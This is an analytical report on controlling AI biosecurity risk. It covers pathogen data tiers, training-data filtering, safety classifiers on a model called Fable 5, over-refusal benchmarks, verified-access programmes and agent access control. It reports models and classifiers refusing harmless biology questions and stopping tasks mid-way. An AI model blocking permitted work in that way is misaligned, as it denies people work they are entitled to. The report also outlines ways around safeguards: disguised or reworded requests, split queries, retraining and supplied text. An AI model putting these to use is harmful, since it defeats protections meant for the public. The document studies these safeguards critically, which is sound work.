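| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Users who pass screening in advance | A secure environment with extra identity checks and records of where data came from |

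Suppose the laboratory with the respiratory virus sequences a new sample. The sequence by itself would belong in BDL-1. If the scientists then measured how different mutations affect the virus's ability to spread in humans, the measurements would belong in BDL-3. They would belong in BDL-4 if they identified variants that spread better than the natural virus and the virus came from a family that could cause a pandemic. In general, data that links a genetic change to its effect ranks higher than the sequence alone.

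In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and only checked results leave. OpenSAFELY, a system for health research in England, already works this way with patient records. Training an AI model inside such an environment would be harder. It would need far more computing power, and the operator might have to keep the finished model inside, because releasing it could also release much of what it has learned.

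The proposed rules cover only newly created data. Restricting published data would achieve little because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, nobody can recall it once it is on the open web. New data is easier to control because producing it takes laboratories, money and expertise, while the computing power and code for training a model are widely available. However, the rules could not reverse what existing models have learned, nor stop anyone from retraining a filtered protein model on viral sequences that are already public. Their value depends on how much more a future model could learn from future experiments.

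Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it. A committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and the researchers could appeal.

Bloomfield and colleagues base their tiers on the assumption that data about what a virus does is much more useful to a model than its sequence. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the tiers if models can generalise well enough from such data. They also assume that a model needs data on a type of virus to perform well on that type. Maiwald and colleagues' protein study supports this second assumption. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, performance on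 the others mostly held up, which suggests that the models learned each family largely from its own data.

How much data the controls should cover is unsettled. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, asks whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or whether they would have to cover broader sets of biological data. Axios reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, although Bloomfield and colleagues say the group endorsed data controls in general. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still treats the levels as a proposal.

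### Outbreaks and open data

Critics worry that such controls could harm public health. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites the World Health Organization's position that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

The difficulty is lifting restrictions in time. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a generally supportive commentary, applies the proposal to the start of that pandemic. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus's spike protein attaches to human cells, and vaccine developers were using the early data to choose candidates. Much of that work would probably have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. The World Health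 Organization did not declare a pandemic until March, so an expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

The problem may start earlier than the commentary suggests, because the first genome would have counted as BDL-1 data. An exception that takes effect automatically when doctors report an unknown respiratory illness would avoid the delay, but it would also release the data when it could be especially useful to people who would misuse it. For a new human virus, the automatic exception still seems better, because many people need the data and losing a few weeks could do enormous harm.

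### Ways around a gap in knowledge

A model can use information it never learned if someone includes that information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested their models with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. The laboratory's agent could therefore start out ignorant of respiratory viruses and become fairly competent once the scientists upload their papers. An agent that can search the web may find such information without an upload.

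O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little danger where information is so easy to find, because a person could look it up without the model. This is plausible for a single fact but less convincing for a task that requires finding forty papers, reconciling them and working out what they imply, which is the sort of work people now give to agents. Circuit breaking did help here, because it made the models worse at using the supplied text, and in most tests combining it with filtering was at least as good as either measure alone. But no defence they tried withstood further training and supplied text together.

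A company that keeps its model on its own computers could make use of the same weakness. It could offer everyone a filtered model and connect only trusted users to a library on the missing subject. This would restore the vetted laboratory's access to virology knowledge without a second model.

A model can also learn part of a restricted field from data in related fields. Maiwald and colleagues further trained a filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. This closed 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model in predictions about viral mutations, and 33% on a separate set of viral tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports a related doubt among some experts, who note that methods for designing biological molecules often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

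Filtering more broadly brought diminishing returns in the protein study. With models of 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but had only 1.6 times the effect on viral proteins. Text lacks the labels that proteins come with, so a broader filter soon removes ordinary science too. Chen and colleagues found that chemistry and biology suffered most when they filtered too aggressively.

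Even a perfectly precise filter makes a model less useful for legitimate work, because the knowledge it removes is dual-use. A model that predicts viral mutations badly is less helpful to someone choosing which variant next year's vaccine should target. Tests on neighbouring subjects do not measure this loss, because it is within the removed field. The loss affects every user, including those the developer would trust with the knowledge.

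Anthropic and the company AE Studio have tried to avoid this by making the knowledge removable. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a model with a separate compartment for each sensitive field. When the model trains on virology, only the virology compartment changes. The developer can later delete that compartment from the public version and keep it in a version for a vetted laboratory. With four fields, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. In experiments on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a compartment worked about as well as filtering and was about as hard to reverse.

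Anthropic has not applied the method to any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out real tasks. Anthropic also warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Offensive cybersecurity is a likely example, since a model that can repair code has already learned much of what it needs to find flaws in it.

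## Can a model be made to decline questions in one field?

A developer that leaves virology in the training data can still try to stop its model from answering questions about it. The developer can train the model to refuse, or run a separate safety classifier, and many developers do both. The classifier is much easier to change afterwards. Anthropic can change Fable 5's classifier without retraining the model, and can loosen the restrictions for a customer it has vetted.

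### How developers build a safety classifier

The work starts with written rules about what is in scope, which Anthropic calls the classifier's "constitution". A rule such as "block virology" would be too vague, because the rules have to specify whether to allow or block a parent's question about flu vaccination, a student's exercise on how viruses copy themselves, and a laboratory's request for help with growing a virus.

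The developer then turns the rules into training examples, labels each one as in or out of scope, and trains a classifier on them, usually a small one so that it can check exchanges quickly. In a typical design, the classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which it flags an exchange. As in data filtering, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer needs clearer rules, better examples or a more capable classifier. The classifier also has to withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, for instance by disguising what a request is for.

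When the classifier fires, the system either refuses or falls back to a weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which reports the company's safety tests, describes a response that depends on how someone reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, the most recent Opus model answers instead and the user gets a notice. Requests from programmers' own software are blocked with a stated reason, unless the programmer has set up a fallback.

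A fallback makes a false positive less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. But it is safe only if the weaker model is weak enough. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 at its launch in June and to Opus 5 by August. If Anthropic keeps using its latest Opus model, people with harmful intentions will get a more capable fallback with each release, and the company will have to keep checking that the fallback is still safe.

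### Biology in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's recent models already had classifiers that blocked harmful chemical and biological requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic kept these and added much broader ones, because tests of the model had left the company less sure where the danger began. Anthropic judged that the underlying model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts.

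The strongest sign that a model can make up for missing expertise came from an exercise on a harmless problem. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a language model specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the pairs included a plant disease specialist. Two of the three pairs without one outperformed all three pairs with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. However, six pairs is a very small sample, and nobody tested the plans in a greenhouse.

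Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes similar rerouting for certain requests about chemistry, cybersecurity and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). The company said it had favored coverage over precision in its classifiers to launch sooner. It later explained that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. People who wanted help with code or contracts therefore got Fable 5 earlier, but biologists could not use it for most biology questions.

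Many researchers were angry, partly because Anthropic had at first planned to downgrade some requests without telling the user. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at the company: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Anthropic replied that Fable 5 handled 95% of cases without rerouting. That average covers every subject, so biologists could have been rerouted much more often than other users. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* adds that various users reported blocks on harmless requests, and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

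Over several weeks Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, made new training data and retrained the classifier. It announced the resulting 85% drop in biology-related fallbacks on 7 August. Doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work, but virology, toxicology and molecular design were still closed, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Fable 5.1 followed in September with the same biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

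### Rare dangers and frequent false alarms

The 85% figure is less informative than it looks. In August, Anthropic presented it as a drop in all biology-related fallbacks across its products, but in September as a drop in how often the classifier fires on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Only the August version would include fallbacks that the classifier was right to trigger. Neither announcement gave the number of harmless requests that Fable 5 still blocks or the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses. Anthropic reported only that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

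An example with invented numbers shows why the missing rates matter. Suppose users send 1,000,000 queries, of which 100 are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous queries and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 95 dangerous queries and 19,998 harmless ones, so under 0.5% of the flagged queries would be dangerous.

The general formula for the dangerous share of flagged queries is

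(p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of all queries that are dangerous, c is the share of dangerous queries that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless queries that it wrongly flags. When p is tiny, the harmless queries dominate the result even if f is small.

Now suppose that the developer rewrites the rules and wrong flags fall to 0.3%. The classifier flags about 3,095 queries, of which 3% are dangerous. Almost 17,000 harmless queries get through that the old version would have blocked, and the classifier catches as many dangerous ones as before. The total number of flags has dropped by 85%. But a careless rewrite could produce the same drop:

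| Classifier | Dangerous queries caught | Harmless queries flagged | Total flagged | Dangerous share of flags | Dangerous queries missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 95 of 100 | 19,998 (2%) | 20,093 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Narrower, equally good at catching danger | 95 of 100 | about 3,000 (0.3%) | about 3,095 | 3% | 5 |
| Narrower, with more misses | 50 of 100 | about 3,000 (0.3%) | about 3,050 | 1.6% | 50 |

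The number of fallbacks does not distinguish the two narrower classifiers, although one misses ten times as many dangerous queries as the other. There is no evidence that Anthropic's rewrite increased the number of missed dangerous queries, but the 85% figure does not rule it out.

Ordinary tests can also make a classifier look far more precise than it will be in use. If a developer tested the broad classifier on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless queries, about 98% of its flags would be correct. Among real users, it would flag more than 200 harmless queries for every dangerous one. This is a good reason to respond to a flag with something mild, such as a fallback, since closing the account behind every flagged query would mostly remove innocent users.

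Very low false positive rates are also hard to prove. *BioFirewall* (2026) presents a system that screens AI agents' plans for writing and editing genomes. The system refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate is about 1%. At that rate, a million harmless queries would produce 10,000 false alarms. The limit also assumes that the 288 plans are independent, but the developers generated them by varying details within fixed templates. This test also doesn't measure how many hazardous plans the system would catch.

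A miss rate of 5% can also be worse than it sounds, because people can try again. If each rewording of a dangerous request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 versions would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that detects the underlying request may block every version, but a person who finds a disguise that works may be able to reuse it.

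### Vaccines, venom and the safety margin

Better rules can remove many errors, but some requests are hard to classify under any rules. Anthropic's two examples of dual use, live vaccines and captopril, show why. A rule that blocks help with growing dangerous pathogens will also block people who grow them to make live vaccines. The developer could add an exception for vaccine work, but then anyone could get around the rule by mentioning a vaccine.

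The same problem arises at an earlier stage of research. The blood pressure drug captopril came from the study of snake venom, which a rule against questions about how toxins work would have stopped. An exception for drug discovery would also help a poisoner who claimed that purpose. The classifier has only the request to go on, and the difference lies in what the person will do with the answer. Anthropic therefore blocks dual-use research as a category, along with clearly harmful requests.

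The classifier also blocks requests that are very likely harmless but close to dual-use ones. Classifiers make mistakes near their boundary, so a boundary exactly at the edge of dual-use research would let some dual-use requests through. With this safety margin, more of the mistakes affect harmless requests instead. At launch the margin covered most of biology, so the people affected included schoolchildren revising for exams and patients trying to understand a blood test. The August update narrowed the margin, but Anthropic expects some very low-risk questions to keep triggering the classifier.

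The margin also complicates claims about false positives. The August announcement counts harmless requests inside the margin as false positives. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which seems to exclude anything the company blocks on purpose. Under the system card's definition, a developer could report fewer false positives while blocking just as many harmless requests.

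### Measuring over-blocking from outside

Outsiders can measure over-blocking by sending a model harmless questions and counting the refusals. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test with no named author, did this for Fable 5's launch classifier. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard exam collection, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
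|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics, computer security | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how the body senses taste and smell. The higher block rate for school biology than for virology is presented as a key finding, but with 15 questions each, the gap could easily be chance. The more striking result is that four virology questions got through a classifier meant to stop almost all of biology, so even a very broad restriction can evidently miss some of the questions it targets.

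The test also showed that a block in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, appeared as an error message. When one agent gives tasks to others, a single such error can stop the whole job. If the laboratory's agent had to read fifty papers, one blocked paragraph might also stop its work on the other forty-nine.

Two larger studies report results for other models but not for Fable 5. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein design in May. It used 47 sets of three requests, and only the target protein changed within each set. One set asked for a protein that binds tightly to EGFR (an ordinary human protein), then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and then to a bacterial toxin on the US list of controlled agents.

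Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the requests about ordinary human proteins, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6% or less. Across four Anthropic models, the refusal rate for harmless proteins was about 10% for predicting a protein's structure and 84% for designing an enzyme. These models seem to have reacted to the word "design" or something close to it, even when the target posed no known danger.

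Opus 4.6 had refused 33.3% of the harmless requests, so the rate more than doubled in one release. Weidener and colleagues point out that this brought no improvement on the dual-use requests, but Opus 4.6 already refused all of those, so their test could not have shown an improvement. The newer safeguards may have been better at catching disguised requests, which the study did not include.

The score used to compare models is the refusal rate on dual-use requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 did best, refusing 81.7% of dual-use requests and 3% of harmless ones. The score is useful because a model can't do well by refusing everything. But it counts every refusal of a dual-use request as a success, even though those requests described legitimate research. For example, a protein that binds a toxin could be the start of an antidote.

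*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, separated the two kinds of error more carefully. Fifteen experts wrote 398 prompts that models should refuse to general users and 144 that they should answer. Many of the harmless prompts were deliberately close to the boundary between the two groups. The team gave each prompt to 52 models, ten times each.

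Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the risky prompts, more than any other model tested, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, often because they refused few prompts of any kind. The harmless prompts that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were concentrated near the boundary between harmless and risky, as one would expect from a safety margin. Opus 4.8, Fable 5's first fallback, refused about 95% of the risky prompts, so a sensitive question that Fable 5 passed to it may have been refused anyway.

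Stricter safeguards did not always block more harmless work. Between May and July, the share of risky prompts that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Over the same period, almost all of its refusals shifted from the model itself to a filter around it. This is encouraging evidence for classifiers, although Gemini had many easy improvements to make at the start. Only Anthropic's models refused more than 90% of the risky prompts, and each of those models also refused at least a tenth of the harmless ones.

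An average can also hide a gap in the rules. One topic, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret for safety reasons, accounted for 42–45% of the risky prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. A developer whose rules leave out a topic may also leave it out of its own tests, so outside testers are especially useful for finding these gaps.

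A determined user can also switch to another model. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts. A classifier on Fable 5 therefore protects mainly against misuse that requires abilities freely available models lack. That protection may still be substantial, because *BioTIER* recorded only whether a model gave a substantive answer and did not check whether the answer was correct.

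## How do people with legitimate work get through?

A vaccine developer needs to know which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so might a person who wants a virus to escape immunity. If someone asks a model about this, a safety classifier has no information about who is asking, but verified access gives the AI developer that information. Wybitul (2025) uses this example in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* to argue that AI developers need information about users from outside the conversation, because anyone can type a false explanation into a chat.

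### The case for access controls

Wybitul proposes that developers and outside experts sort a field's content into categories by risk and decide what check, if any, each category requires. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. As the model produces an answer, a classifier assigns it to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the required credential. If not, the system can refuse and tell the user which check to complete. If the classification is uncertain, the system can log the exchange and hold the answer for a further safety review. An identity check would have a one-time cost of less than $2 per user.

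Wybitul considers verified access a strict improvement for questions that a developer would otherwise refuse, since legitimate users gain access and nobody loses it. But a blanket refusal also stops people with bad intentions, so the claim holds only if the check stops practically all of them too. The claim also assumes that the developer leaves the restrictions on everyone else unchanged. A developer that offers verified access may find a broad block easier to defend, because it can tell any professional who complains to apply.

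Wybitul would also require verification for some questions that models now answer, because a person can split a harmful request into several ordinary-looking ones. He expects this to affect legitimate users only slightly. He estimates from Anthropic's usage data that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Like Anthropic's 95% figure for Fable 5, that average is a poor guide to how specialists would be affected, and a virologist might encounter the check on most working days. But passing it once could open the whole category, in which case the main burden would fall on virologists who can't pass.

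The larger problem is that credentials do not show what someone will do with an answer. A passport shows only who they are, and a biosafety certificate shows only that they have had training. Credentials are still useful evidence, because most people who hold them have ordinary jobs in the field. Wybitul expects identity checks to work mainly by deterring people and leaving a trail for investigators. That would reduce the dilemma considerably but not solve it, despite his paper's title. The system would also still depend on a classifier to recognise the category, and he notes that nobody had tested the methods he suggests for that task.

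### Anthropic's three tiers for cybersecurity

Anthropic has since built a detailed version of this idea for cybersecurity. Its models for the general public block most cyber work, which Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes as inherently dual-use. Professionals had two ways around the block for the previous six months. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, and an early version of the Cyber Verification Program offered vetted users a single level of access to other models. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced that single level with three, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

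| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
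| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

A penetration test is an attempt to break into a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. A red team plays the attacker in such tests. Nobody needs approval for everyday work such as reviewing code or patching known flaws.

Higher tiers require more evidence from applicants. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. An organisation also gives its registration details. For Red Team Access, a company's own team must prove that the company has a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand,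 and show its competence through professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A specialist testing firm can instead offer one public credential in its own name, such as an accreditation.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test systems of this kind and list the tasks they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify. Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access, since their main task is to protect their own systems.

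Many of the other conditions are meant to stop unapproved people from using approved access. Organisations in every tier must use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. They must also replace their API keys, the codes that let software log in to Claude, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer accept long-lived keys. The two higher tiers already require such authentication, along with background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic.

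Organisations vouch for these controls themselves, although Anthropic's software enforces some of them. In Claude Console, the company's platform for developers, an organisation that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 seats loses access in every workspace until it is back within it. In the two higher tiers, only members of the team named in the application can have a seat.

Some acts remain forbidden in every tier:

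- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

The last rule can catch only people who state their intent, so Anthropic also relies on monitoring. Participants must let it retain their data, for 30 days by default with Mythos models, though organisations already exempt from retention can stay exempt for internal work. Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting within the programme's rules. A security firm needs separate permission to use Claude for clients, who may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester who asks about virology is blocked just as anyone else would be.

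The bottom tier is easy to enter. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations, but now a freelance bug hunter with a passport and a paid subscription can apply and expect an answer in about two days. This seems reasonable for mostly defensive work if the monitoring is good, since an identity check does little more than remove anonymity. The programme also gives Anthropic considerable influence over the security industry, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this influence as a new centre of power.

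### Biology at Anthropic and OpenAI

Biologists waited longer for access. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced in August 2026 that the first participants had joined an access programme for life scientists, which the company was setting up with the US government. That programme is now the Life Sciences Verification Program. Researchers can apply through it to use the advanced biology abilities of Anthropic's latest restricted model, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Anthropic's published rules for cyber access are detailed enough to specify how long a small firm must have been registered, but the Mythos page gives no comparable criteria for life scientists.

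The loss to an excluded scientist depends heavily on their field. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference that Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Because the test covers science broadly, the average gap could be small even if a virologist loses a lot.

OpenAI has two routes, both for organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers work with the company's general-purpose models. The other route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised in the life sciences. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced access in April for qualified business customers in the United States, and OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. At launch, GPT-Rosalind outperformed the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in a test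 of laboratory research skills. A laboratory without GPT-Rosalind was therefore at a disadvantage in some tasks but could still use AI for biology.

Customers do much of the supervision. For trusted access to the general-purpose models, the proposed research must fit the institution's mission. The institution must also have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees the programme. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised access or misuse, and must cover the costs of third-party claims arising from use that breaks the terms. OpenAI can suspend access at its discretion.

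OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for GPT-Rosalind's preview, required institutions to apply least privilege by giving the model only to people with a defined and approved need and withdrawing access promptly when that need ended. The person who submitted the form had to pass a government ID check.

Approved users still face some limits. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a programme for select institutions that allowed more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocked answers associated with weapons. Anthropic's list of forbidden cyber acts is similar, but individuals can apply to have some of Anthropic's cyber restrictions lifted, whereas OpenAI requires an institution for biology. The stricter rule for biology is probably sensible, because a company can often patch a software flaw within days, while a new pathogen would spread through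 people who have no comparably quick fix.

### A framework for biological AI tools

Specialised biological tools, such as models that design proteins, often come from university groups that have no department for vetting users. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, offers guidance for these developers. Under this guidance, the developer first judges how useful a tool would be for misuse, then chooses whether users can download the full model or reach it through an API, which lets them send requests to a model on someone else's computers.

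| Risk level | Example | Who can download the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or genome sequences, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | A design tool for one virus that doctors use in gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
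| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The developer confirms that a user is identifiable and legitimate by checking an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. A user who must also show a reason for access might have a video call or show a government ID, then point to publications or other evidence of scientific work. For a specific project, the developer looks at grant documents or institutional oversight, or contacts one of the user's colleagues who knows the plans.

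If the laboratory with the respiratory virus wanted a level 3 tool, an institutional email address might be enough to use it through an API, but the scientists would have to prove more about themselves to download it. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version through an API, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the model's parameters.

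From level 2 upwards, API access requires one step less proof than a download because the developer keeps control of the model and can monitor its use, for instance by looking more closely at a user who sends an unusual number of requests. Carter and Butchello admit that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped, so the lower requirement may be too lax for level 4 tools. Their framework draws on case studies, interviews, a workshop and the way companies that make DNA to order screen their customers. They did not test how many impostors the checks would catch. Developers also have to estimate a tool's risk level from a list of misuse scenarios and warning signs, such as an ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, even if they lack biosecurity expertise and can't afford to hire it.

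### Who is wrongly shut out?

Any check will reject some legitimate people and admit some dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people seek access to a virology tool and 10 of them are dangerous. A check that admits 80% of the legitimate applicants and 10% of the dangerous ones would admit 7,992 researchers and one dangerous person, and reject 1,998 researchers. A stricter check that admits 50% and 2% would reject 4,995 researchers and admit an average of one dangerous person for every five such groups of applicants. The stricter check might be justified for a tool that could help start a pandemic, but it would be unreasonable for one that predicts how a harmless enzyme folds.

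Some researchers would be more likely to be rejected than others. Carter and Butchello found that measures of legitimacy often favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A large pharmaceutical company already has background checks and someone responsible for insider threats, but a six-person laboratory may have neither, even if it is the first to sequence a new virus. Location is another barrier. GPT-Rosalind was closed to organisations outside the United States for almost five months, and the certificates that Wybitul would rely on do not exist in every country.

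Some people may also decide not to apply. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought scientists might withhold identifying information, fearing that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Other interviewees expected some foreign scientists to find it difficult to join a platform run by the US government. Similar concerns could discourage a foreign grid operator from seeking Anthropic's Specialized Access, since the operator would have to describe its work in a review that involves the US government.

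Developers can reduce these losses by accepting different kinds of evidence. Anthropic lets a small testing firm without a public accreditation qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, describes its services publicly, employs at least two certified testers and provides a recent report or client reference. Wybitul suggests manual approval for scientists who cannot get the usual certificate. Carter and Butchello would let applicants explain an unusual affiliation, and one interviewee wanted a person rather than an automated check to assess the answers. Reviewing this evidence takes staff time that universities with small budgets and high turnover may not have. Shared platforms could handle vetting for many tools, but interviewees expected them to be expensive to set up and maintain.

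### Who is wrongly let in?

Anthropic partly documented the opposite failure in September 2026, when it published a report on people who had misused its models. Five of the cases involved dual-use biological research that could have helped with biological weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. The company does not know whether these researchers were trying to develop a deadly pathogen, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

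Suspicious requests can resemble ordinary science. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, mentions possible gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In one case, according to the American broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application that involved such research. This is a problem for verified access because Carter and Butchello's framework treats grant documents as evidence of a legitimate project, even for the riskiest tools. If a suspicious proposal won funding, those documents could help its author get access. For the riskiest tools, someone has to judge the project itself as well as confirm that it exists.

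In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a former US assistant secretary of defense, says only trusted researchers should have AI tools with this level of biological ability. He would deny them to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea because he says those states continue to develop biological weapons. A rule based on country is easier to apply than a judgement about intent, but it would exclude a Chinese vaccine scientist with no link to any weapons programme and would not stop a dangerous person in a trusted country.

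These cases do not show that verified access has failed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it reports only one case of misuse of Fable or Mythos models, which was illicit distillation. That is mildly reassuring, but few people had verified access then, and the company can report only the misuse it detected.

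The same report shows why vetting the account holder is not enough. Criminals stole an AI API key in one of their break-ins and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The seven-day limit in the Cyber Verification Program would have ended their access sooner, unless they could also steal the replacement key. A legitimate user can also turn malicious after approval, or lend an account to a colleague who would have failed the check. Anthropic's seat limits and OpenAI's 24-hour reporting rule address these risks, though the reporting rule works only if the customer notices the misuse.

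Monitoring can catch some of what the first check misses, but it reduces privacy. Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. A laboratory's prompts may also reveal unpublished results or a patentable drug. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep their data, including prompts, in cloud storage they control rather than Anthropic's, while automated checks run on it.

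## How are AI agents kept out of critical infrastructure?

Verified access determines which people can use a model. When a water company or grid operator connects an AI agent to its own computers, it must also decide what the agent can do there. The most sensitive are operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and transport. The usual way to keep an agent out of them, or limit what it can reach, is access control, which security engineers developed for human users and ordinary programs.

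### Identity, permissions and least privilege

When an engineer at a water utility logs in to the control software, she gives a username, which is identification. She then proves that the name is hers with a password or hardware key, which is authentication. Each time she tries to read or change something, the software checks whether she has permission, which is authorisation. A billing clerk can also prove his identity, but he should not have permission to change how much chlorine goes into the water.

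The simplest way to grant permissions is by role. Anyone with the role of shift operator can change pump settings, for example, while an analyst can only read them. Roles are easy to manage but coarse, since a shift operator has the same permissions on her day off. Attribute-based control takes more facts into account, so a utility could let her change a setting only at her own plant, during her shift and from a control-room computer.

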